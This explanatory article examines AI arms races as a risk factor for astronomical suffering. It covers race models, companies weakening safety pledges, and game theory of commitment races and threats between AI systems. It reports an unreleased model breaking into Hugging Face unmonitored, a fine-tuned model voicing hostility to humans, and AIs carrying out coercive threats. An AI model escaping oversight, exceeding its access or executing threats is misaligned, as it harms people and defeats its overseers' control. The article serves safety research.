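# AI arms races as a risk factor for astronomical suffering

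## What s-risks are and how arms races entered the argument

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. An AI arms race is a competition between developers or states to be first to build or deploy the most powerful AI. Several s-risk researchers think such a race makes s-risks more likely because it encourages careless design, hostile motives, and threats and conflict between AI systems. They have made this argument piecemeal since 2013, often in essays and research agendas mainly about other topics.

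Two organisations work mainly on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), or CLR, describes its research as mostly about how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation between powerful AI systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded in 2020, has a broader scope, covering the ethics of suffering and worst-case outcomes for all sentient beings. According to *S-risks*, a profile by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on the subject. CLR hoped to raise $400,000 for 2026, and the Center for Reducing Suffering asked for $200,000 in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025*. Most of the literature is therefore the work of a few authors who know one another, and much of it is openly exploratory.

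### Definition and kinds

The usual definition comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). The paper defines s-risks as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with the future suffering that people should expect and could do something about. Happiness elsewhere does not cancel this suffering. In the paper's example, an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones is an s-risk, even though the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one. In his talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), Max Daniel used a simpler threshold of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

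Suffering could hardly reach that scale on one planet, so in most of the scenarios civilisation spreads through space, runs enormous numbers of digital minds that can suffer, or both. Philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could suffer at all.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorted s-risks by cause. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. For example, a future economy might run on digital workers that suffer, because they are the cheapest way to get the work done and nobody in charge cares enough to pay for a kinder one. Factory farming works like this today, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk because the suffering would have to exceed the present total by several orders of magnitude.

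In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering on purpose, as an end or as a means. For example, a sadistic dictator might use advanced technology to inflict it, or one side in a war might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the other yields, and then carry out the threat.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals starving and eating each other on a great many planets. Baumann worries about these least, because nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere.

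### Risk factors

Any particular story about how an s-risk might happen is highly speculative. Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks*, a 2019 blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, therefore looks for risk factors, which are not themselves the bad outcome but make it more likely or more severe. He borrowed the idea from disaster planning. A weak government does not cause a flood, but it may bungle the response and so make the damage worse. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a comparison with medicine, where some factors predispose people to one disease and others to many.

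Baumann names four:

- Advanced technological capability. Without it there is a ceiling on how much suffering anyone can create.
- Lack of effort to prevent s-risks. Powerful actors may not know about the danger, may not care, or may be under too much competitive pressure to act.
- Inadequate security and law enforcement, so that nobody can stop the actors who want to do harm.
- Polarisation and divergence of values. Factions with little in common find it hard to compromise, and some of them may come to want to hurt the others.

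Arms races appear under the second heading. Baumann writes that an "arms race dynamic" may reward developers who skimp on safety to go faster, and at worst may lead to escalating conflicts between competitors. He adds that this would also make other risks more likely. In the medical comparison, a race is like a factor that makes a patient vulnerable to many diseases, and much of the case against racing would hold even if s-risks were impossible.

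In his entry on security, Baumann suspects that strong defences may be a bigger worry for s-risks than weapons that favour the attacker, which strategists tend to fear because they tempt someone to strike first. If nobody can attack an actor, nobody can deter it either, whatever it does inside its own territory.

He also thinks the factors compound, and guesses that a world with all four is more than four times as bad as a world with only one. He reasons that one working part of society can make up for another that has failed. Even if the technology is powerful and few people care about suffering, fair political compromises can give those few a say in decisions. That may be enough to prevent the suffering, since it is probably avoidable. Without such compromises, the few who care would have no way to influence the outcome.

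This is a guess, supported by a mechanism but no data. If it is right, arms races look worse than their place on the list suggests. A race between hostile states would plausibly make the technology arrive sooner, deepen the rivals' hostility, and leave less room for precaution, worsening three of the four factors at once. Baumann does not draw that inference himself.

### From Tomasik's essay to the present argument

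The worry about AI races is older than the literature on s-risks. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, wrote that states might adopt even obviously risky systems for competitive advantage, and that the powers most cavalier about risk would be more likely to take the lead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (October 2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build AI first.

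Two months later Brian Tomasik wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). It barely connects AI arms races to suffering risks, even though Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with more or less coining the term "suffering risk".

Tomasik predicts that governments will probably end up controlling advanced AI, because no competent military would leave something so dangerous in private hands. They might then mishandle it because they don't understand the risks, or use it for totalitarian ends. Hostility between states makes both more likely, he argues, because it worsens risk-taking, motives and judgement. A country that fears losing will cut corners on safety to improve its odds. It will also be more inclined to use AI as a weapon, and less inclined to build one that serves anybody else. His example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to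 give an AI the values that people would hold if they knew more and had thought for longer. He suspects that in a cold war, Americans would refuse to include the Chinese. The pure version of the proposal might still take Chinese values into account, since Americans who reflected for long enough would come to count them anyway, but a cruder vote on the AI's goals probably would not. He says least about judgement, remarking on little more than that conflict makes mishandling AI more likely.

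The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. In a later revision, Tomasik points out that they also would not share what they learned about making AI more capable, which would slow everyone down. He leaves the net effect open.

Tomasik mentions suffering once, when he remarks that if everyone went more slowly there would be room to "expand the pie, and reduce suffering". He doesn't argue that a race would lead to suffering on an astronomical scale, so anyone who cites the essay for that claim has to supply the argument. He also says a race between governments "could easily be preferable" to one among a dozen private developers, where coordination might be impossible. Governments that saw the danger could at least impose moratoria on private work.

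He was also unsure whether to publish the thought. A friend had warned him that governments might start an AI race sooner if they took the idea seriously. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that their government would not hold AI back, since a foreign power would then develop it first. Tomasik suggests that if open discussion did prove dangerous, people could promote international cooperation without saying why.

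His "gut feeling", though, was that talking is not too risky. Popular films already contain the basic idea, and governments cannot work out how to verify an agreement about a technology they have not thought about. A government that considers the problem decades ahead is also less likely to panic, because it has time to negotiate before it loses much ground. This last reason is probably his best, but it depends on having those decades, so it weakens as powerful AI comes closer.

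The connection to suffering came later, in steps. In 2016, Althaus and Gloor observed that when a compassionate faction is in conflict with an uncompassionate one, threats to cause suffering can be used for extortion. Baumann (2017) listed international cooperation against AI arms races among the ways to reduce s-risks, but said little about why it would help. Daniel pointed out in a talk the same year that agents competing for the same resources can cause suffering that all of them would rather avoid, and the argument depends on this point. Baumann's 2019 list put the race, the skimping on safety and the escalating conflict together in two sentences.

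DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (CLR, 2023) gives the fullest version of the link, though only in part of a paragraph in a long article. Races could worsen both alignment failures, where an AI pursues goals that its designers did not intend, and cooperation failures, where AI systems end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off. Safety measures against rare worst cases do not improve a system's average performance, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to neglect them. Laboratories that do not coordinate will also train their AIs separately, which may leave the systems with incompatible standards for bargaining.

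### The chain

Put together, the argument has three links:

1. Developers or states race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. The race makes careless design, hostile motives or conflict between AI systems more likely.
3. Careless design, hostile motives or conflict makes it more likely that some powerful agent causes suffering on purpose, on a vast scale.

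No one author defends this whole argument at length. Tomasik argues only for the second link. Baumann and DiGiovanni extend the argument to s-risks, but briefly, and they also consider harm that isn't deliberate. For example, an AI that has escaped its designers' control might run suffering computations because they were useful to it, which would be an incidental s-risk.

DiGiovanni complicates the third link by pointing out that better alignment does not reliably reduce s-risks. It could give a malevolent person a controllable AI, or it could produce a near miss, an AI whose goals come close to human values but contain an error that makes it produce suffering. A race that damages alignment therefore does not necessarily raise s-risks by doing so.

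Another difficulty is that a race might last years, while suffering on a cosmic scale presumably has to last much longer. Baumann notes that s-risks depend on what happens once technology has matured and the world has reached a steady state. A race therefore matters only if its effects are permanent. DiGiovanni describes how the first AI able to beat its rivals and protect its own goals from change might set the conditions for everything afterwards. Without some such lasting effect, later generations can undo the damage and the third link fails.

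Baumann says that s-risks are significantly more likely in an AI race than if the competitors manage to coordinate. Even so, the probability could be low. To take invented numbers, if the chance were one in a thousand with coordination and a race doubled it, it would still be only one in five hundred. DiGiovanni says that nobody has made a case for s-risks being highly probable.

### Are s-risks too improbable to matter?

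Many people's first reaction to s-risks is that they are far-fetched, and there are decent reasons for this. Nothing like an s-risk has ever happened, so there is no direct evidence for one, and hardly anybody wants suffering for its own sake. On the second point, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that future agents may come to share the values people today would hold after careful reflection, or may value things that mean nothing to us. Given how many sets of preferences are possible, it would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we disvalue. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, but admits that this is hard to know because there is so little research.

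Althaus and Gloor answer that many separate routes lead to astronomical suffering, and that people underestimate how quickly small chances add up. Small chances do add up, but the answer helps only if the individual routes are not themselves negligible. Ten independent routes with a chance of one in a thousand each give a total of about one in a hundred, while ten at one in a million give about one in a hundred thousand.

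DiGiovanni's reply is more relevant. Technological progress could make it possible to settle space and give powerful agents the means to increase suffering enormously. They would then need only an incentive, which they can have without wanting any suffering. For example, an agent might threaten to cause suffering in order to get something else. This reply doesn't supply the missing evidence, but it avoids the argument from preferences, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves allow that someone might create suffering minds for strategic reasons.

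They are also optimistic because a civilisation coordinated enough to avoid extinction and spread through space would probably be good at cooperating. That inference could fail in an arms race. If the AI that wins the race also settles space, this could happen without anyone having learned to cooperate.

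## How racing may lead to careless design and hostile motives

### A model of the race

The claim that racing makes developers careless usually rests on a model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's s; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

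A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's working AI is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that serves it best given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium).

In one example, two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 know each other's strength and have an enmity of 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is zero, so the weaker team can win with safety just under 0.5, which is worth about 0.5 to it. Letting the stronger team win would be worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the weaker team cuts its precautions to win. To prevent this, the stronger team must lower its safety level to 0.8. The weaker team would then need safety below 0.4 to win, which is worth less to it than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it gets by losing,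 so it has no reason to try. The stronger team wins, with a 20% risk of disaster.

With an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing to the weaker team, so it will take any risk to win. The stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster to 60%.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Close races are therefore more dangerous. If the leader's capability were 0.9 and the runner-up's 0.85, with an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would be 0.05 and the risk would be 95%.

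The teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by skimping. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, interprets µ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Setting µ to 1 in the formulas gives these average risks of disaster:

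| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk, with one exception that the table doesn't show. If teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

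Surprisingly, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams knew almost nothing about these, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish their models' test scores, so they have probably moved towards the right of the table, where teams know more.

The model's results depend on its assumptions. It assumes that each gain in safety brings an equal loss of speed and that the teams cannot negotiate. It gives every disaster a value of 0, so an s-risk counts as no worse than human extinction. It also caps enmity at 1, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, the kind an s-risk researcher would worry about most.

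Later models relax some of these assumptions. In one part of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development ends in disaster less than about 51% of the time, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92%, both are safe. Between those thresholds, either outcome is stable, and each developer does best to be safe if it expects the other to be safe. The percentages depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, but the result suggests that the outcome of a race can depend on what rivals expect of each other as well as on how much they dislike each other.

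*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust their speed. In the model, the danger grows as the leading firm's capability gets further ahead of safety. Faster progress on safety makes the firms more willing to slow down, but an equilibrium in which both firms race still exists even if safety advances at almost the maximum speed of capability.

All of these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also assumes it, although it argues that racing is against the racer's own interest. Assuming this trade-off does not show that real developers sacrifice safety for speed.

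The race model also leaves out what the teams learn from one another, and with it the point in Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay that secrecy between rivals would slow capability research as well as safety research. This is a fair objection, but a delay helps only if somebody uses the time. If secrecy slows both kinds of research in the same proportion, the AI arrives later with the same precautions. The race model suggests a better version of Tomasik's point. Rivals who pool their capability research end up close together, and close races are dangerous, so secrecy might preserve a leader's margin for caution. But Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology to build trust and reduce enmity, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

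### Do real developers loosen their safety practice?

Racing matters more for s-risks if developers drop the precautions against them first, as DiGiovanni expects. A rushed developer still wants a product that doesn't delete customers' files, because customers would leave if it did. But testing whether a model would carry out a cruel threat against another AI brings in no revenue, and nobody would know if the test prevented a catastrophe.

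That seems right, but a developer without rivals has no commercial reason to run the test either. The race makes a difference only if, without it, developers would have spare time and money and would spend some of it on dangers this remote.

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Some of these frameworks are direct evidence that developers take their rivals' behaviour into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found thirteen frameworks. At least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or implicitly to how risky a model is compared with competitors' models.

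OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it lower its own requirements if another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises to announce it and to stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available without them.

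Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could apply this clause reliably. It would have to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and developers struggle to judge even their own models and protections. Some harms grow with the number of users, so a second careless company would add to them. One company's lapse could also release many others from their commitments at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more people.

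Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a pledge to pause development. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, it had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

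Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now commits to delaying development if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. It also commits to delaying if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. This second commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, which is close to the leader's behaviour in the race model, where precautions depend on the size of the lead. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

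Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers' report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, also credits the companies with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but calls those frameworks weak. Developers often lack internal checks that might counter commercial pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero for involving internal auditors.

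In August 2026, however, OpenAI slowed its own training for safety reasons, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had preliminary evidence that another, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI described these measures in its own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

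But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company adopted the safeguard after an accident. Developers may respond reasonably well to dangers that first appear as small accidents, but an s-risk might come without such a warning.

There is fairly good evidence that competition loosens safety commitments, since developers give it as a reason. The evidence that competition has already made their systems less safe is weaker. A clause that permits lower standards does not prove that a developer has used it, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while reckless ones press on, has not yet arisen. These commitments also concern dangers such as weapons, hacking and sabotage. We can only infer that competition would weaken safeguards against astronomical suffering too, though the inference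 is natural because those safeguards have even less commercial value.

### How careless training could produce a hostile AI

Careless training creates an agential s-risk only if it produces an AI that sets out to hurt someone, and an AI can escape control without having that aim.

Training might produce hostile motives by selecting for spite, a willingness to harm others even when doing so harms oneself. Suppose a developer trains AIs by making them compete and keeps whichever finishes ahead. An AI that gives up one point to make its rival lose three gains two points on that rival, so it is more likely to be kept. A vengeful disposition can also help an AI, because others avoid provoking an agent that is sure to retaliate. DiGiovanni compares this with how evolution produced malevolent traits in humans.

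AI systems could also acquire hostile motives more simply, by imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, and people are often vengeful. DiGiovanni gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in early 2023.

He does not say that racing makes either outcome more likely. If it does, it would have to be because hurried developers use whatever training method gets results and spend less time looking for harmful side effects.

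In one experiment on language models, such side effects spread well beyond the training task. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while the worst-affected model in the study gave them about half the time.

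The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they changed the examples so that the user wanted the same insecure code for a class on computer security. It seems to have depended more on the apparent intention behind the code than on the code itself.

This makes it more plausible that a narrow mistake in training could make a model broadly hostile, but the behavior is still far from an s-risk. GPT-4o answered most of the questions normally, so it doesn't seem to have been steadily pursuing a goal, and saying that humans should be slaves is different from wanting them to suffer. The researchers also chose the bad training data deliberately, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a hurried developer would make such a mistake.

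Near misses result from a different kind of error, in which an AI learns goals that are almost right. DiGiovanni gives a harmless precedent from OpenAI. The company meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug reversed the goal, and the model produced as many of those outputs as it could. In a subtler case, an AI might try to fill the universe with happy minds but have the wrong idea of happiness.

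The case against racing is weaker here because most failed attempts at alignment would not produce an AI that seeks suffering for its own sake. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI with such a goal might still kill everyone, or run suffering minds because they were useful. A near miss requires a developer to mostly succeed at aligning the AI and then make a mistake, so racing may make near misses less likely if it leads developers to do a much worse job.

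Whether a race raises or lowers the risk depends on what developers would have achieved without it. The race raises the risk if they would otherwise have aligned the AI completely, but haste leaves them with one unchecked error. If they would only have got most of the way, and haste means that they barely try, the race lowers it. A reversed sign is the sort of bug that more testing would catch, so there is some reason to worry about haste at the last stage. Nobody knows how likely developers are to get that far.

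The argument from indifference is also weaker for present-day AI. It treats an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random from all possible goals, but developers train language models on human writing, which is full of cruelty and concern about suffering. The results of Betley and colleagues suggest that a little extra training may be enough to turn a helpful character hostile. Spite and imitation also do not depend on alignment nearly succeeding. So careless training could plausibly produce a hostile AI, but it is hard to say that more carelessness always makes this more likely.

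### The people in charge

A race might also change what people want to do with an AI that obeys them. Tomasik worries about weaponised AI and the exclusion of a rival's values. He also remarks in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that racing would be pointless if Americans and Chinese did not care which government won. In the race model, enmity would then be zero.

Exclusion could be self-reinforcing. If each side expects the winner to ignore its interests, losing becomes worse, enmity rises, and both sides cut more corners. Tomasik does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from adding his point to the model. But ignoring a defeated rival's values is very different from torturing anyone. A state that built an AI weapon would have the means to cause suffering, but the argument still lacks a reason why it would use them on an astronomical scale.

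Retribution is one possible reason. Many people believe that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. DiGiovanni suggests that hostility towards outsiders can strengthen this belief, and that a dictator might inflict extreme punishments to display power. He also thinks retributive values could last, since they appear throughout history. A long and bitter race would give each side many grievances. But most people who want revenge want it against particular enemies, and want it to end. Retribution would reach a cosmic scale only if somebody built it into a system that never stops punishing, or greatly expanded who counts as guilty.

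Some leaders might enjoy cruelty. Psychologists use the term "Dark Tetrad" for four traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Because these traits tend to occur together, DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at manipulation and keen on power. Such a person could keep causing suffering indefinitely if they had advanced AI and a secure hold on government.

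An AI race might also bring ruthless people to power and lead governments in a hurry to remove the checks that would restrain them. This is more plausible if the race lasts through several changes of leadership, or if secrecy hides abuses from courts and voters. A short race may be run by whoever already holds office. DiGiovanni recommends stronger checks and balances inside AI laboratories, partly to keep malevolent people from gaining control, but he does not claim that racing promotes such people.

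A sadistic ruler also needs an AI that obeys. If racing makes developers so careless that nobody can control the AI they build, the ruler loses power along with everyone else. The danger from malevolent leaders is greatest when developers learn to make AI obedient but the race has left nobody able to restrain the person giving the orders.

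## How racing may lead to threats and conflict between AI systems

AI systems could also cause suffering by coming into conflict with each other, even if none of them is hostile and each obeys a decent owner. Such a conflict can be a bargaining failure, in which every party ends up much worse off than under an agreement they could have reached. Bargaining failures need explaining because it seems that clever agents should avoid them. If two countries would end up splitting a territory 60–40 after an expensive war, they could agree to that split now and save the expense.

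### Why rational agents might fight

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from three explanations of war that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995:

- The sides cannot make credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others have good reason to believe. Neither then trusts the other to keep to a settlement.
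- Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate.
- The sides cannot divide what they are fighting over, or pay each other off.

Clifton sets indivisible stakes aside because of an argument by Robert Powell. Suppose, for example, that two countries want a territory worth 100 that they cannot split. The stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and each would suffer losses worth 20. Fighting is then worth 70 − 20 = 50 to the stronger country and 30 − 20 = 10 to the weaker one. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. This is worth 70 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one, so both do better than they would by fighting.

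The simulation only works if the countries have already solved Fearon's other two problems. They must agree on the 70%, and the loser must accept the result. If the weaker country lost the simulation, it would get nothing by accepting and 10 by fighting anyway.

Private information can also make war hard to avoid. Clifton cites a result by Fey and Ramsay about rivals who know how much damage war would do but not how strong the other side is. Peace then requires a settlement that would satisfy each side even if it were as strong as it could be. If the prize is worth 100 and each country at its strongest would expect to win 70% of the time, each would demand 70 minus the damage it would suffer in a war. Both demands can be met only if that damage is at least 20 for each country, so in this model more destructive weapons make peace easier.

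AI might remove the commitment problem, because an AI could let others inspect its code or alter itself so that it could not break a promise. But it could use the same abilities to commit itself to carrying out a threat. In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore also lists incompatible commitments as a cause of conflict, along with false alarms such as the mistaken detection of a missile launch. Any of these could lead to a catastrophic conflict between AIs that are each aligned with their owner.

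### Commitment races

Clifton models incompatible commitments with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. For an AI, driving on means committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets its demands. The payoffs are, for A and then B:

| | B holds back | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A commits | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

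If B sees that A has already committed, B must choose between a payoff of −1 for holding back and −10 for crashing, so it holds back and nobody crashes. But A gets the better outcome, so each side wants to bind itself to its demands before the other does. This is called a commitment race. Clifton compares making such a commitment to visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

The danger comes when both sides choose without seeing what the other has done. The game then has an equilibrium in which each side commits with a probability of 0.1. Holding back and committing are both worth −0.1 on average, since committing gains 1 nine times out of ten and loses 10 the other time, so neither side can do better by changing. Both commit, and crash, in one game out of 100.

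A race could make developers more likely to act without knowing what their rivals have chosen. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that close races resemble simultaneous play, because developers lock in their choices before they can observe those of their rivals. When one developer is clearly ahead, the follower can adapt to the leader's choices.

Torges discusses how developers choose the features that govern their AIs' bargaining, using a different game from Chicken. His point also applies to Chicken if developers fix an AI's demands before release. If the AIs choose their own demands later, the important delay is the time one AI takes to verify another's commitment. The gap between their release dates may then not determine whether one AI knows of the other's commitment before making its own.

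DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives an example of how delays in verification could lead to incompatible demands. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in their demands before either learns that the other has done so. The demands would then total 120% of the resource, and neither side could back down.

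Each AI could try to remedy this by committing to 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni replies that a rival who saw this exception could exploit it by demanding more, so the AI might prefer to commit unconditionally. Waiting to see the rival's demand has the same drawback. DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that the rival may have decided to demand more from anyone who looks first, since looking suggests a willingness to adapt.

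In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an AI that can't yet make the commitment it wants may deliberately avoid learning about its rival's commitments. The rival then gains nothing by committing early to influence it. But the rival may be doing the same, in which case both AIs are again choosing their commitments without knowing the other's.

More openness would not necessarily help. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely can catch it building a doomsday device before building one of its own. But openness can also give countries more reason to make such irreversible commitments, since there is little point in making one that a rival can't see.

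These examples show that agents can come into conflict even when they fully understand the situation, but they are less informative about races. DiGiovanni does worry that early AIs, or the people overseeing them, will make crude commitments in haste. A race would plausibly make that more likely, though he doesn't make that connection there.

### Separate training

Torges also describes how AIs might clash even if neither tries to commit first. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Stravinsky would give them more enjoyment in total, while Bach would share it more equally. An AI trained to maximise the total and an AI trained to share equally would make different proposals, each reasonable by its own standard, and if both insisted, they would get neither concert.

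One AI might also make a threat that it thinks is credible, while another, trained separately against different opponents, takes it for a bluff and refuses to give in. Aligning each AI with its developer would not prevent this. Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and nearly caused one anyway.

An AI might reject an unfair offer even if the alternative were war. Others could exploit an AI known to accept anything, so training might reward it for refusing. It might also learn to refuse by imitating people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject splits they consider unfair, even though this costs them money.

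People's ideas of fairness depend partly on where they grew up. Torges cites a study in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. People from different cultures may also cooperate less with each other, but Torges considers the evidence weak because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have more direct evidence from machine learning. They trained simple agents with the same learning algorithm in separate runs, then paired agents from different runs. One test was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. This game has one obvious way to cooperate, and the separately trained agents found it. In a repeated version of the concert game, they often failed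 to coordinate and did worse than they could have.

Modern language models may have more in common than those agents did, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their opponent's decision-making was to their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of the nine always betrayed an opponent with 0% similarity and always cooperated with one at 100%. They often reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its opponent regardless of the stated similarity.

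When the models also played Chicken, with the same payoffs as Clifton's, the similarity score affected their behaviour mostly when it was low. So models that recognise their rivals as similar might avoid some conflicts, which weakens the argument from separate training. Recognising similarity isn't a dependable safeguard, though, because Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise, and agents can reason alike and still want different shares.

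Competing companies would train their AIs separately even if none of them were in a hurry. Racing makes a difference if it stops them from agreeing on common standards or leaves them no time to test their systems against each other. That seems plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that racing causes incompatible standards.

### How conflict could become suffering

Most conflicts between AIs would destroy resources or kill people rather than create vast numbers of suffering minds. The route to an agential s-risk runs mainly through threats. Clifton describes a game in which a threatener demands something from a target. The payoffs are for the target and then the threatener:

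| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target would give in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target would refuse | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The threatener gains by making a threat if it expects the target to give in, but does better to leave the target alone if it expects a refusal. The target would rather give in than suffer the harm, but if it can convince others that it would refuse, nobody has a reason to threaten it. Each side therefore benefits from looking stubborn, and if both really are stubborn, the threatener carries out the threat.

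This requires the threatener to carry out its threat after the target has refused, which lowers its own payoff by 2 and gains it nothing. If it were free to reconsider, it would not carry out the threat, so the target could safely refuse. Clifton suggests that it might go ahead to protect its reputation in later disputes, because it has learned a human preference for punishing refusals, or because it has committed itself in advance.

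Threats could be worth making even if most of them failed. With these payoffs, a threatener gains on average if the target gives in more than two times in seven (about 29%). An AI that expected targets to give in 30% of the time would therefore make threats, and if it had committed to following through, it would expect to carry out the other 70%. Clifton does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the payoffs.

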